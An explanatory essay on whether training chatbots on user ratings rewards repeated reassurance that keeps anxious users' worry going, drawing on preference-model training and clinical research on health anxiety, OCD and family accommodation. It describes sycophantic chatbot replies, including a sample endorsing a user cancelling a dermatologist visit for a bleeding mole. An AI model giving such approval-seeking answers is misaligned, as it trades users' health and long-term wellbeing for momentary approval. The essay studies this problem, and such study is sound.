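# Training AI on User Approval and the Risk of Rewarding Reassurance That Prolongs Anxiety

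## User ratings as a training signal, and what counts as reassurance

Companies that run AI chatbots train them partly on how people react to the answers. A thumbs-up, a heart emoji or a choice between two answers shown side by side becomes data, and later versions give more answers of the kind people liked. Clinical psychologists hold that repeatedly giving an anxious person the answer they most want to hear can do harm, because the relief soon fades and the repeated reassurance can help keep the anxiety going. If both are true, training on momentary approval may push chatbots toward answers that are bad for anxious users.

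Suppose a user describes a small, evenly brown mole on the forearm that has not changed in years, and asks a chatbot whether it is cancer. The chatbot answers that this is very unlikely and lists the changes that would call for a doctor. The user feels better and gives a thumbs-up. An hour later the mole is the same, but the worry is back and the user asks again. The log of the first exchange shows a correct answer and a satisfied user, but not that the worry returned. A thumbs-up on any later answer would also leave out what happened afterward.

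### How a reaction becomes a reward

A chatbot starts out as a language model that has learned to predict text. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), developers then fine-tune the model on ideal answers written by people or existing models, and then apply reinforcement learning. In this stage, the model writes answers to a prompt, one or more reward signals score them, and developers update the model to make high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.

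A user rating, meaning a user's immediate verdict on an answer, cannot fill the role of reward directly, since during training the model writes new answers that no user has seen. So developers train a second model to predict the verdict. Where the data are comparisons, this is a preference model (engineers usually call it a reward model). *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), a textbook, describes it as a neural network that takes a prompt x and an answer y and returns a single number, r(x, y). Its training data are pairs in which somebody chose one answer, y_c, and rejected another, y_r. Training adjusts the network to make this quantity small:

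−log σ(r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z)

The σ term is the network's estimate of the probability that a person would pick y_c. If the network scores the chosen answer two points above the rejected one, that probability is 0.88 and the loss is about 0.13. If it scores the chosen answer two points below, the loss is about 2.13 and the correction is larger. The loss depends only on the difference between the scores. A high score therefore means that people would probably pick this answer over another, and does not measure how much the answer helped anyone.

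Usually, x contains only the current conversation. If the mole user asks again in a new chat, the preference model can't distinguish the repeated question from a first one.

Single reactions, like comparisons, can serve as a training signal. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes an example from Meta's chatbot, where users can press on an answer and leave a heart. Only about 0.1 percent of messages get one. The researchers assembled a million examples, oversampled the hearts until they made up a tenth of the set, and trained a network to predict the probability that an answer would receive a heart. They used that probability as a reward alongside two others, for helpfulness and safety, which were based on expert annotators' judgments. Helpfulness had a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3, while the heart predictor had a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3 in three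 otherwise identical training runs. For each prompt, the model wrote four candidates and learned from the best-scoring one, with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point. In a live test, the model trained with the heaviest weight on hearts received 28 percent more of them than the model trained with no weight on hearts.

Han and colleagues chose the heart partly because it correlated with retention. When the share of hearts on a user's first day was ten percentage points higher, the odds that the user was still active in the second week were 8 percent higher. Retention is a reasonable sign of satisfaction for most purposes, but it is also extremely high for the mole user, who comes back every hour.

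### Approval as one input among several

An approval signal is any training reward that developers compute from users' immediate reactions, including their choices between side-by-side answers. Few large developers describe training on such a signal alone. OpenAI says it tries to reward answers that are correct, helpful and safe, that follow its Model Spec (its written rules for model behavior), and that users like. The company added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as another signal in its April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which it withdrew within days.

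Meta's practice varies between products. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) covers the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The main reward was a preference model built on the choices of trained annotators. The team also built models to predict users' behavior, such as whether a user would leave a thumbs-up or continue the conversation within ten minutes. It judged these predictors unsuitable as direct rewards and used them only to help rank candidate answers, from which it drew training examples.

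Written principles are another input. Anthropic uses a long document, *Claude's Constitution*, that describes the character it wants its model Claude to have. In it, Askell and Carlsmith ask Claude to give weight to the user's long-term flourishing as well as immediate interests, and warn that technology can easily serve people's short-term interests to their long-term detriment. Developers also use AI graders, which are language models that score or compare answers in place of a person, often against written criteria. Human preferences remain in use too. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists preference data among the material for reinforcement learning, but such data can come from paid annotators or from users, so the entry does not establish that user approval was a training signal.

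The thumbs buttons under a chatbot's answers therefore don't show whether it has this problem, because the ratings may be used as a training reward, shown on a dashboard, or barely used at all. Replacing users with annotators doesn't clearly solve the problem either. Annotators aren't worried about a mole of their own, so they have one less reason to favor the comforting answer. But the annotators in Nie and colleagues' project ranked answers by how engaging they were, and when they worked from logs, they judged the final answer in a conversation. Like a thumbs-up, their judgments did not take into account what happened in the following hour.

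### Reassurance and its neighbors

Reassurance means telling an anxious person that what they fear isn't true or won't happen. It is an ordinary kindness, and Karr (2026), a psychologist writing for the International OCD Foundation, notes that it can reduce distress, build connection and help a person move on. (OCD is obsessive-compulsive disorder, in which intrusive thoughts drive people to rituals that temporarily relieve the distress.) Clinicians call reassurance seeking excessive when the person raises the same worry again after getting an answer. *When COVID-19 strikes mental health*, a study of a questionnaire on the subject in Peru, cites a similar definition, the "repeated solicitation of safety-related information" that the person already has.

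The wording of a question does not settle whether the person asking wants information or reassurance. A handout, IOCDF's *Distinguishing Information-Seeking and Reassurance Seeking* (2014), contrasts a person who asks once, in order to know, and accepts the answer, with one who asks repeatedly, in order to feel less anxious, and argues with the answer or wants it rephrased. The mole user's first message fits the description of information-seeking, and the second fits that of reassurance-seeking, even if the wording is identical. A clinician interviewed in Psyche's *What to do when your urge for reassurance has gone too far* looks for a real gap in knowledge. A mole that has started to bleed creates such a gap, and the user then needs medical advice however many times they have already asked about the mole.

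*Why Do People with OCD and Health Anxiety Seek Reassurance Excessively?* (Halldorsson and Salkovskis, 2017) distinguishes seeking reassurance, which aims at more certainty of being safe from harm, from seeking support, which aims at help in coping with the distress. In interviews with ten people with OCD and ten with health anxiety, those with health anxiety did not report seeking support. Twenty interviews are too few to support broad generalizations, but the mole user resembles the second group, and someone who came for certainty may well rate an offer of support as a failure to answer. According to the paper, the field has no agreed definitions of "reassurance" and "support", so studies that use these words should be compared with care.

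Accommodation, a term from research on families, is a wider category than reassurance. Aaron, Conran and Kiel (2026), in *Family Accommodation and Preschool Dysregulated Fear Interact to Predict Child Anxiety*, use it for the ways relatives change their own behavior to reduce or avoid a child's anxious distress. Common forms include giving reassurance, speaking for the child and helping the child stay away from social events. The usual alternative is a supportive response. *Efficacy of a parent-based treatment for children and adolescents with obsessive-compulsive disorder*, the plan for a Dutch trial of a parent-only program, describes this as acknowledging the child's anxious feelings and expressing confidence that the child can cope with them. Validation, in the sense of treating a feeling as understandable, covers only the acknowledgement.

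Applied to the mole, the differences look like this.

| Term | What the reply does | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reassurance | Tells the user that the feared thing is not so | "From what you describe, cancer is very unlikely." |
| Accommodation | Changes the usual way of doing things to spare the user distress | "Send me a new photo whenever you're worried and I'll compare it with the last one." |
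| Validation | Treats the fear as understandable, with no verdict on the mole | "It makes sense that this frightens you." |
| Supportive response | Acknowledges the distress and expresses confidence that the user can bear it, without settling the question again | "The worry is back, and that's hard. I think you can get through this evening without going over the mole again." |
| Sycophancy | Agrees with the user where the facts or the user's interests do not warrant it | To a user whose mole has begun to bleed and who wants to cancel the dermatologist: "You know your own body. Cancelling sounds sensible." |

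The supportive reply would be a bad answer to the first question, when the user had no information yet. It suits the repeat.

### Why a test for false agreement can miss it

AI developers already test for sycophancy, but those tests mostly don't cover reassurance. Anthropic describes sycophancy as telling users what they want to hear rather than what is true and helpful. *Position* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes it as unjustified agreement or endorsement. A typical test checks whether the model gives way when a user states a mistaken opinion or pushes back against a correct answer. The mole user has no mistaken opinion for the model to adopt. The reply that cancer is very unlikely is true and contradicts the user's fear, so it would pass such a test whether the user was asking for the first time or the twentieth.

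The test misses repeated reassurance because each reply is fine by itself and the fault lies in the sequence. Stretching the word to cover the twentieth reassurance, which is certainly what the user wants to hear and arguably no longer helpful, would not change what the test detects. Anderson and colleagues describe a user who keeps asking about ambiguous romantic signals and keeps hearing that the other person is probably just busy. That answer need not be wrong, they write, but over weeks it can delay an honest look at the situation, and no evaluation of single replies will penalize it. *Can I Trust My Body?* (2026), a three-year first-person study of using ChatGPT during panic attacks, similarly argues that what matters for people in acute distress and medical uncertainty is how each successive reply affects their checking.

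Even a test scenario about reassurance can measure something other than whether the reassurance helps. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) includes a scenario similar to the mole example. A teacher who has found a lump near her collarbone, and already has an appointment, asks for reassurance but says it "helps for maybe twelve minutes". GPT-4.1 replied warmly that sometimes the best thing is to keep repeating kind, true things. AI judges scored it 9.0 on restraint in giving advice, against 4.5 for GPT-5. The teacher had asked for no advice, so the high score is fair as a measure of restraint, but it doesn't show whether the reply helped her out of the loop she had described.

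*A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) tests for the reassurance loop directly. A simulated user with OCD repeatedly asks whether a feared outcome will happen, and the auditor checks whether the chatbot keeps reassuring the user or gently limits reassurance and encourages them to tolerate some uncertainty.

### The claims to be checked

The case against training on approval depends on five claims, and some of them could hold while others fail.

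1. Approval favors reassurance. Anxious users would have to rate an answer that settles the fear above one that leaves it open. This sounds obvious, but the comparison has to involve a good supportive reply. That people prefer comfort to a cold refusal is a different finding.

2. Training amplifies the preference. A tilt in the ratings has to survive a mixture in which other rewards may pull the other way. A chatbot might also reassure too much for reasons that have nothing to do with ratings, for instance because the people who wrote its model answers were being kind, and in that case a better feedback signal would leave the cause in place.

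3. Repeated reassurance maintains anxiety. The usual account, as in *The role of reassurance seeking in obsessive compulsive disorder*, is that the relief is temporary and that the habit keeps people from finding out that what they fear does not happen.

4. Reassurance from a chatbot acts like reassurance from people. Barkhuff (2026), in *Reassurance Robots*, read 100 posts about AI on a Reddit forum for OCD and found people who had turned to ChatGPT so as to stop asking parents or friends. That suggests the chatbot fills the same role, though posts that one researcher gathered and coded cannot show that it has the same effect. The effect might be stronger, since a chatbot is available at any hour and does not get tired of the question. It might also be weaker: Halldorsson and Salkovskis describe people with OCD as seeking reassurance partly to hand over responsibility for the feared harm,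 and it is not clear that anyone can hand responsibility to software.

5. A later measure would do better. The proposed replacement is a delayed outcome, meaning how the user fares days or weeks after the conversation in symptoms, daily functioning, regret or progress toward a goal. Anderson and colleagues argue for rewards of this kind, and accept that follow-up data are hard to collect without bias and raise problems of privacy. All the other claims could be true and this one could still fail, if the later measure turned out so sparse and noisy that a model learned less from it than from the thumbs-up.

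## How reassurance relieves anxiety and can keep it going

*Morbid preoccupations, health anxiety and reassurance* (Salkovskis and Warwick, 1986) made an influential early case that reassurance prolongs anxiety, focusing on people who constantly worry about being ill. Salkovskis and Warwick argued that asking for reassurance and checking one's own body are forms of avoidance that help maintain the worry. They followed the short- and long-term effects of medical reassurance in two patients, and the results fitted this account. They also reported that a treatment designed to eliminate reassurance worked quickly. Two patients can't establish much, and the treatment also aimed to get them to face their fears and think differently about them, so the improvement may not have come from removing reassurance.

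Health-anxiety researchers quoted in AusDoc's *5 ways to help patients with health anxiety* compare reassurance to an addictive drug because it brings immediate relief that soon wears off.

### The cycle

The cognitive-behavioral account explains a lasting problem by how people interpret things and what they do in response. For the user with the harmless mole, the cycle starts with an unwanted thought that it might be cancer. Many people have such thoughts and forget them. But people prone to health anxiety, as Lucock, Morley and colleagues explain in *Responses of consecutive patients to reassurance after gastroscopy* (1997), hold beliefs about illness that make an ordinary symptom look serious, and they are so preoccupied with their bodies that they notice many symptoms. The distress comes from the interpretation, so someone else could look at the same mole and not be worried.

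Distress leads a person to ask for reassurance, the answer brings relief, and then the doubt returns, often in a slightly different form. One patient told Halldorsson and Salkovskis about leaving the doctor's consulting room relieved and immediately thinking of another question. The user who asked about a mole might wonder whether they described it accurately, or whether mentioning a slight itch would have changed the answer. Every answer leaves something out, so the cycle can continue indefinitely.

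Still, one might expect the twentieth correct answer to settle the matter. Psychologists have proposed several reasons why it doesn't.

### Why the fear might not wear out

The simplest explanation is negative reinforcement, the strengthening of a behavior because it removes something unpleasant. Asking for reassurance relieves the distress for a while, so the person is more likely to ask again the next time it comes. Similarly, leaving a party early when anxious strengthens the habit of leaving parties.

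Negative reinforcement explains why people keep asking for reassurance better than it explains why they stay afraid, since someone could in principle keep asking while becoming less afraid. It may not fully explain the asking either. In Halldorsson and Salkovskis's interviews, all ten people with OCD said reassurance typically made them feel better. Only five of the ten people with health anxiety said the same, although eight of those ten sought it daily. Perhaps occasional relief is enough to keep the habit going, or perhaps relief was not their main aim. Six of the ten with health anxiety said they asked in order to prevent or prepare for a catastrophe.

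Lucock and colleagues point out that reinforcement also affects the person giving the reassurance. A doctor sees the patient relax, concludes that reassurance works and gives more of it. Hospital specialists, who often don't see the patient again, may never learn that the worry came back. A chatbot trained on thumbs-up data is in much the same position.

Another explanation is that seeking reassurance can keep people from learning that what they fear is unlikely to happen even if they don't seek it. Someone who fears a burglary and asks every night whether the door is locked can attribute each night without a burglary to having asked. If they had gone to bed without asking, the same uneventful night would have been evidence against the fear.

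This is less straightforward with the mole, because the chatbot has correctly told the user that the fear is unfounded, and the user couldn't have learned that from a single uneventful night. But an evening without an answer can teach the user that the uncertainty is bearable and that distress tends to subside on its own. A user who gets a reply within seconds misses the chance to learn this.

Another explanation comes from a 2002 model by the psychologist Stanley Rachman, who treated reassurance seeking as related to compulsive checking. As *The role of reassurance seeking in obsessive compulsive disorder* summarizes the model, reassurance makes the threat seem smaller and less likely, and it also makes the person feel less responsible for whatever might happen. A woman with OCD told Halldorsson and Salkovskis that when she wasn't sure she had turned off the bathroom taps, she would call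 someone in on the pretext that a tap was doing something strange, never asking whether the taps were off. That person would then be the last to have looked at the taps, so anything that went wrong would not be her fault. Seven of the ten interviewees with OCD talked about shedding responsibility, compared with two of the ten with health anxiety, so this explanation probably fits the user with the mole less well.

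Experiments support part of this explanation. *The role of reassurance seeking* describes an experiment in which participants put in a situation of high responsibility and threat reported more need to check and seek reassurance than participants in a low-responsibility, low-threat situation. Halldorsson and Salkovskis (2023), in *Therapists’ beliefs about excessive reassurance seeking and helping manage it*, cite a 2019 experiment by Leonhart and Radomsky as showing that asking for reassurance transfers perceived responsibility. The rest is an inference that if the transfer covers only these taps on this evening, and the person still believes that preventing every accident is up to them, they will need to pass on the responsibility again tomorrow.

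### What happens after the answer

Lucock and colleagues tracked how worried patients were after a doctor reassured them. The patients had come to a hospital clinic for a gastroscopy, in which a doctor examines the stomach with a camera on a tube. One experienced physician told 50 of them that nothing was seriously wrong, and right afterward 49 said they felt reassured. Before the consultation, right after it, and a day, a week, a month and a year later, the patients rated how worried they were about their health and how strongly they believed that something was seriously wrong. The researchers split them into three groups by their scores on a health anxiety questionnaire.

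Worry fell in all the groups as soon as the patients heard the good news. It was still lower a month later among those with low or medium health anxiety, but among those with high health anxiety it was nearly back to its old level within 24 hours and stayed there for the rest of the year.

The groups had fewer than 20 people each, and the researchers chose some of their analyses after seeing the results. A more basic limit is that every patient got the reassurance, so nobody knows how the most anxious patients would have fared if the physician had said less. The study shows that reassurance failed to help these patients for more than a day, but their worry did not rise above its earlier level when it returned.

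A larger study, *Reassuringly calm* (Salkovskis and Kobori, 2015), found a similar pattern. In it, 153 people with OCD, 50 with panic disorder and 52 healthy people recalled how they usually felt after receiving reassurance and after being refused it. Both patient groups described relief, followed by a return of the discomfort and the urge to ask. The healthy group reported no significant return. People who sought more reassurance also reported a stronger return. These are recollections, though, and patients who have learned in therapy that reassurance backfires may remember it that way.

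Halldorsson and Salkovskis note that, in this research, people with OCD felt better after getting reassurance than after not getting it, even though the benefit faded. In another study, cited in *The role of reassurance seeking*, people with OCD reported a greater urge to ask when nobody reassured them. So asking again doesn't by itself show that the previous answer did harm, because the person might have asked again without that answer.

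One study contains a hint of actual worsening. Stark, Kiely and colleagues (2004), in *Reassurance and the anxious cancer patient*, recorded the appointments of 95 people in remission from breast or testicular cancer. Doctors gave some reassurance in 97 percent of the appointments. The patients' general anxiety fell after the first appointment but was back to its starting level before the next one. The size of the immediate fall was unrelated to the amount or type of reassurance the doctor gave, so some of the relief may have come from the appointment being over.

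The hint concerns remarks that doctors volunteered before the patient had raised any worry, such as "you look well". Among the patients who were most anxious to begin with, those who heard few such remarks were less anxious by the next appointment, and those who heard many were more anxious. The recordings showed little relation between how worried patients looked and how often doctors made these remarks, which is evidence against the explanation that doctors were simply responding to visible worry. The result is still fragile. When the researchers took other variables into account, volunteered reassurance predicted a rise in anxiety only among the most anxious patients, not across the whole group. The final measurement also came just before an appointment, when a cancer patient has good reason to be nervous. And these patients hadn't asked for the reassurance, whereas a user who types the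 same question again is asking for it.

### Whether the reassurance is what keeps it going

To find out whether reassurance maintains anxiety, researchers have to compare people who got it with similar people who didn't. The best evidence of this kind comes from trials of medical tests. *Reassurance After Diagnostic Testing With a Low Pretest Probability of Serious Disease* (Rolfe and Burton, 2013) reviewed 14 randomized trials with 3,828 patients whose symptoms, mostly indigestion or back pain, were unlikely to mean anything serious. Some patients had a test, such as an endoscopy or an X-ray, and the others had ordinary care or treatment without the test.

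Three of the trials measured worry about serious illness. After more than three months, the odds of being worried were 13 percent lower among patients who had been offered the test, but the margin of error ran from 45 percent lower to 39 percent higher. Two trials measured general anxiety, which was slightly higher in the tested group, though the difference could easily be due to chance. These trials give little support to the common belief among doctors that a normal result reassures patients.

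Rolfe and Burton suggest that the tests do bring relief, but that it fades before anyone measures it. The trials checked on patients after weeks or months, while observational studies suggest that worry can return within hours of a normal result. In one of the back-pain trials, patients were willing to pay for the reassurance of a normal X-ray, so the X-rays would have counted as a success under an approval signal even though they made no discernible difference to patients' worry.

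The review supports the claim that reassurance doesn't last, but gives much less support to the claim that it does harm. If being reassured once made people more anxious in the long run, the tested patients should have ended up clearly worse off than the untested ones, and they didn't. They may even have sought less help afterward. After Rolfe and Burton excluded two outlying trials, the tested patients were somewhat less likely to return to their doctor, though doctors would have to test 16 patients with indigestion, or 26 with back pain, to prevent one repeat visit. In some of the endoscopy trials, many of the untested patients had an endoscopy later, which weakened the comparison. Above all, these were mostly single tests of patients who hadn't been selected for anxiety, while the theory is about anxious people who are reassured repeatedly.

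Studies of people who repeatedly seek reassurance are mostly correlational. For *The role of reassurance seeking*, the psychologist Bikem Haciomeroglu gave questionnaires to 53 patients with OCD and 591 university students and staff. One scale measured how many times people seek the same reassurance, with a score of 1 for once, 2 for two or three times and 3 for four to six times. The patients averaged 2.44 and the others 1.74, so asking twice is fairly normal. Among the patients, overall symptom severity did not significantly predict how many times they asked or how often they turned to different sources. It predicted only how carefully they sought reassurance, for instance by watching for vague or inconsistent replies. Haciomeroglu attributes the lack of significant links to the small number of patients.

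In the larger group, Haciomeroglu fitted a statistical model in which unhelpful beliefs lead to symptoms and symptoms lead to reassurance seeking. Symptoms accounted for 26 percent of the variation in how much people sought reassurance. In this model, anxiety leads people to seek reassurance, whereas the maintenance claim is that reassurance prolongs anxiety. Haciomeroglu expects a vicious cycle in which each increases the other, but questionnaires that people fill in only once can't show which effect is stronger. Studies of chatbot logs would have the same problem, because very anxious users would ask for reassurance more often than others even if the answers had no lasting effect on them.

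*A theoretical review of interpersonal emotion regulation in eating disorders* (Christensen and Haynos, 2020) cites a study that followed female college students over time and found that reassurance seeking predicted symptoms of eating disorders. This is limited evidence that reassurance can keep anxiety going, because the study measured a general tendency to seek reassurance and its outcome was not anxiety.

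Exposure therapy, in which patients face what they fear and stay with it until they learn something from it, offers a way to test whether reassurance interferes with learning. Psychologists call actions meant to ward off a feared harm safety behaviors, and Halldorsson and Salkovskis class reassurance seeking as an especially potent one. If safety behaviors block learning, patients allowed to use them during exposure should improve less than patients who are not. Trials do not consistently show this. A 2016 review by Meulders and colleagues found no clear case for either removing or allowing safety behaviors, and later work is also mixed.

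One possible reason is that a safety behavior can get a frightened person to face the situation, and what they learn there outweighs what the behavior keeps them from learning. This counts against the general rule that any form of protection prolongs fear, but it may count less against the specific worry about reassurance. Someone who wears gloves to touch a spider still practices touching it, but if the user asking about a mole needs to practice going without an answer, giving them one ends that practice.

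### When reassurance works

For most people, reassurance works roughly as they hope. Christensen and Haynos give the example of a woman who is nervous about a presentation and turns to a friend. The friend reassures her, she calms down, and the friend feels better too. Such exchanges are common and often benefit both people. The gastroscopy patients with low or medium health anxiety, whose relief lasted, fit this pattern, as do the healthy people in Salkovskis and Kobori's study.

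The form of the reassurance also seems to matter. *Effect of providing information about normal test results on patients' reassurance* (Petrie, Müller and colleagues, 2007) studied patients who were about to have a test for chest pain. Some discussed beforehand what a normal result would mean, some got a pamphlet about it, and a control group got neither. According to *Encounters between medical specialists and patients with medically unexplained physical symptoms*, a review of such studies, the average reassurance score after the test was 42.0 with the discussion, 39.2 with the pamphlet and 35.8 in the control group, and the advantage of the discussion was still there a month later. *An intervention to reassure patients about test results*, a pilot trial in another chest-pain clinic, found no consistent difference between a discussion and a pamphlet. In both groups, about half of the patients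 counted as reassured straight after the clinic, and about half did six months later.

Good explanations can reassure patients without any test. The Incidental Economist, a health-policy blog, quotes Adrian Traeger and colleagues as finding that structured education from a trained practitioner reassured patients with low back pain more than usual care did. The *Encounters* review describes 110 patients with irritable bowel syndrome whose anxiety and fear of cancer fell over a series of consultations. The improvement was linked to seeing the same doctor throughout and to the doctor correctly understanding what the patients thought was wrong with them.

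Some of the encouraging results are weaker than they look. *Patient-reported experiences and views on the Cytosponge test* reports on 1,418 people who swallowed a small sponge on a string that collects cells from the gullet. The share who scored above a threshold for clinical anxiety fell from 24 percent before the test to 12 percent afterward. There was no control group, and some participants had been nervous about the procedure itself, so part of the drop may be relief that it was over. The study of irritable bowel syndrome has a similar weakness, since people tend to see a doctor when they feel worst and might have improved anyway.

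One trial in Rolfe and Burton's review is harder to reconcile with the theory. Researchers offered brain scans to people with chronic daily headache and, in a comparison planned in advance, found that the scan reduced worry about illness more in the more anxious patients. None of the other trials reported such a comparison, so this may not hold in general. But it does mean that high anxiety alone is not a good reason to withhold a clear answer.

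Rolfe and Burton draw a distinction that may account for much of this. Reassurance can bring emotional relief, which is brief, and it can change how the person understands the symptom, which lasts longer. The first answer to the mole user contained both. "Very unlikely to be cancer" brings relief, while the list of changes that would call for a doctor gives the user a way to judge the mole without asking again. By the twentieth time, the user already knows the list, and relief is all that the answer can add. (The list has a risk of its own, since someone prone to checking may go through it every hour.)

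### Where the claim is best supported

The evidence is strongest for people with OCD and people with high health anxiety. Therapists also associate these groups most often with excessive reassurance seeking, according to Halldorsson and Salkovskis's survey of 197 clinicians and researchers. A short questionnaire has some success in identifying people with high health anxiety. In the gastroscopy study, health anxiety scores from before the procedure predicted worry a month after it, with a correlation of 0.70 after adjustment for general anxiety. By the end of the year, the correlation had dropped to 0.30 and was no longer statistically significant.

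The evidence is less clear for other groups. People with panic disorder described the same rebound as people with OCD, but the experts in the survey were less inclined than newer therapists to see reassurance seeking as a common feature of panic. Among the cancer patients, only those with high general anxiety seemed to do badly after reassurance they hadn't asked for, whatever their level of health anxiety. Nobody appears to have shown that asking for reassurance more than once leaves people with ordinary worries worse off.

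How someone asks for reassurance may therefore be a better guide to whether it will harm them than a diagnosis is. The case for harm is most plausible when the same worry returns within hours or a day, nothing about the situation has changed, the person already has the explanation, and another answer could only repeat the conclusion. Even then, the evidence that the relief will be short is stronger than the evidence that it will prolong the anxiety. Withholding reassurance is not necessarily safer. Salkovskis and Kobori call reassurance the only fix that untreated people with OCD have, and they warn that simply telling patients and families that it makes things worse can do harm.

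## Accommodation by families and what trials of reducing it show

Parents of an anxious child often reassure the child repeatedly, as the chatbot does for the mole user, and psychologists have run trials in which they teach the parents to stop. These trials come close to testing what happens when people who keep asking for reassurance stop getting it. But the parents also cut back on other forms of accommodation, which can include lying down next to a child who is afraid to sleep alone, staying home from work or keeping the child home from school. Clinicians expect all of these to prolong anxiety much as repeated reassurance does.

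### How much families accommodate

Researchers usually measure accommodation with a short questionnaire. On the parents' form, the *Family Accommodation Scale* (2025), a parent rates how often nine behaviors occurred over the past two weeks, from 0 (never) to 4 (daily), for a total between 0 and 36. The first item is how often the parent reassured the child. Others include helping the child avoid frightening things and changing the family's routine. Four more questions, which don't count toward the total, cover the parent's distress and how the child reacts when the parent doesn't accommodate.

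Reassurance therefore contributes at most 4 of the 36 points, so a family could halve its score without reassuring the child any less. Because the trials report the total, they can't show the effect of reducing reassurance alone.

Nearly all parents of children with anxiety disorders accommodate the anxiety. *Parent-Child Agreement on Family Accommodation Differentially Predicts Outcomes* (Zilcha-Mano, Shimshoni and colleagues, 2020) cites estimates of 95 to 100 percent, and the mothers in its own sample averaged about 15 points for accommodation. Whether a family accommodates is therefore a poor guide to how anxious the child is, though how much it accommodates might be a better one.

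Among adults with OCD, more accommodation is associated with worse symptoms. Palardy, El-Baalbaki and colleagues (2018) reviewed 17 studies in *Social Support and Symptom Severity Among Patients With Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder*, and all but one found this association. The exception was a study of hoarding that used a different questionnaire, which mixed accommodation with the burden on relatives. A few of the 17 studies shared patients, so their findings aren't all independent.

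Family accommodation and OCD severity are moderately correlated. Palardy and colleagues cite two meta-analyses, one of 14 studies with an average correlation of 0.35 and one of 41 studies with an average of 0.42. Squaring these correlations shows that about 12 and 18 percent of the variation in severity, respectively, is associated with accommodation. The larger meta-analysis found no significant difference between adults and children. *The Relationship of Family Accommodation with Pediatric Anxiety Severity* (Lebowitz, Goodman and colleagues, 2021) also found a moderate association among children with anxiety more broadly when parents filled in the questionnaires.

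The measured link between accommodation and anxiety depends heavily on who reports each. In Zilcha-Mano and colleagues' sample of 104 mothers and children, the correlation before treatment was 0.42 when the mother reported both. It was 0.20 when the mother reported the accommodation and the child reported the anxiety, and 0.08 when the child reported the accommodation and the mother reported the anxiety. Mothers and children barely agreed on how much accommodation occurred. Children may not notice some of it, or may not see it as related to anxiety. But a mother who is very worried about her child may also give high ratings on both forms, which would inflate the correlation.

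As with reassurance seeking, the correlations don't show whether anxiety or accommodation comes first. *Poor emotional regulation in anxious kids is linked to greater family accommodation* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a study in which anxiety severity and accommodation were more closely linked in children who tolerated distress poorly. Accommodation may do these children more harm, or their parents may find it harder to say no.

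### A treatment that only the parents attend

The Yale psychologist Eli Lebowitz and colleagues developed Supportive Parenting for Anxious Childhood Emotions (SPACE) to reduce a child's anxiety by changing what the parents do. The therapist never meets the child. *Efficacy of a parent-based treatment for children and adolescents with obsessive-compulsive disorder* describes the standard course of 12 weekly one-hour sessions.

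Suppose a nine-year-old asks her parents over and over at bedtime whether she will be sick in the night. The parents first learn why accommodation might be a problem and practice supportive responses. Then they chart everything they do because of her anxiety. They might find that they answer the question ten times a night, leave a bucket by the bed and no longer eat out. They choose one of these to change first, such as answering the question, and work out a detailed plan with the therapist.

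Before they start, the parents tell her about the plan in a letter. They might write that they know how frightening the thought is, believe she can cope with it, and will answer the question once each night from Monday. The plan is about the parents' behavior, so it can go ahead even without her cooperation. When she asks again, they give a supportive response instead of an answer. They continue until the change is established, then move on to the bucket or the restaurants. Extra modules prepare them for her reaction, which may include anger.

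The supportive response used throughout this field comes from work with families on reducing accommodation, where it gives parents something to do instead of accommodating. Schooling Frontier's *Parent only training equals CBT for anxious kids*, a blog post for parents, explains why the response both acknowledges the child's fear and expresses confidence that the child can cope. Soothing alone acknowledges the fear but leaves the child thinking it is too much to handle, while scolding demands that the child cope and treats the feeling as a mistake. For a child in tears over a missed elevator, the post suggests: "Missing the elevator is upsetting. The next one's coming. You can wait."

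Researchers have tested such a sentence as part of a treatment with weeks of preparation, in which parents had told the child what was coming. It is easy to ask a chatbot for the sentence without the rest of the treatment, but the trials don't show what the sentence does on its own.

### SPACE against therapy for the child

The main trial is by Lebowitz, Marin and colleagues (2020), in *Parent-Based Treatment as Efficacious as Cognitive-Behavioral Therapy for Childhood Anxiety*. They randomly assigned 124 children aged 7 to 14, all with an anxiety disorder, to SPACE (64 children) or to cognitive behavioral therapy, or CBT (60 children). In the CBT group, the child had 12 sessions of exposure-based therapy. The mother saw the therapist only at the start, middle and end, for about 20 minutes each time, and the therapist gave her no advice on how to respond to the child. Evaluators who didn't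 know which treatment a child had received judged the results. Schooling Frontier gives these figures:

| Outcome | SPACE | CBT |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clinician-rated anxiety after treatment | 7.88 | 8.98 |
| Responded to treatment | 87.5% | 75.5% |
| In remission | 68.8% | 63.3% |
| Parent-rated accommodation, before and after | 16.7 to 8.5 | 14.2 to 7.7 |

The differences in response and remission were not statistically significant. Newswise's *New treatment for childhood anxiety works by changing parent behavior* gives the same response rates but reports remission of about 60 percent in both groups, apparently because it counts only children free of every anxiety disorder. Of the 124 children, 97 (78 percent) completed all the sessions and assessments, and dropout did not differ significantly between the groups.

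Lebowitz and colleagues designed this as a noninferiority trial, which tests whether a new treatment is worse than an established one by more than a set margin. They based the margins on statistical and clinical considerations, and SPACE was noninferior to CBT on every measure of anxiety. A generous margin can make such a result nearly meaningless, but that is less of a concern here because the SPACE group ended up slightly less anxious. A rough calculation from the scores and group sizes suggests that, even allowing for chance, SPACE was at most about half a point worse than CBT on the clinicians' scale.

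So treating only the parents worked about as well as treating the child. This result is striking because the field had assumed that the child must face the fear with a therapist's help. It is less clear that the parents' reduced accommodation is why the treatment worked.

### Whether less accommodation was the reason

The trial had no untreated group, so some of the improvement might have come without treatment. If CBT does better than no treatment in children like these, and SPACE does about as well as CBT, SPACE probably works too, though this evidence is indirect. The trial also doesn't show how much of the benefit came from parents having a therapist to talk to every week.

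Nobody advised parents in the CBT group to accommodate less, yet their accommodation scores fell by 46 percent, compared with 49 percent in the SPACE group. Lebowitz and colleagues found a significantly greater reduction with SPACE, where the scores had started higher. Presumably the children who had CBT became less anxious and needed less help, which could also account for part of the fall with SPACE.

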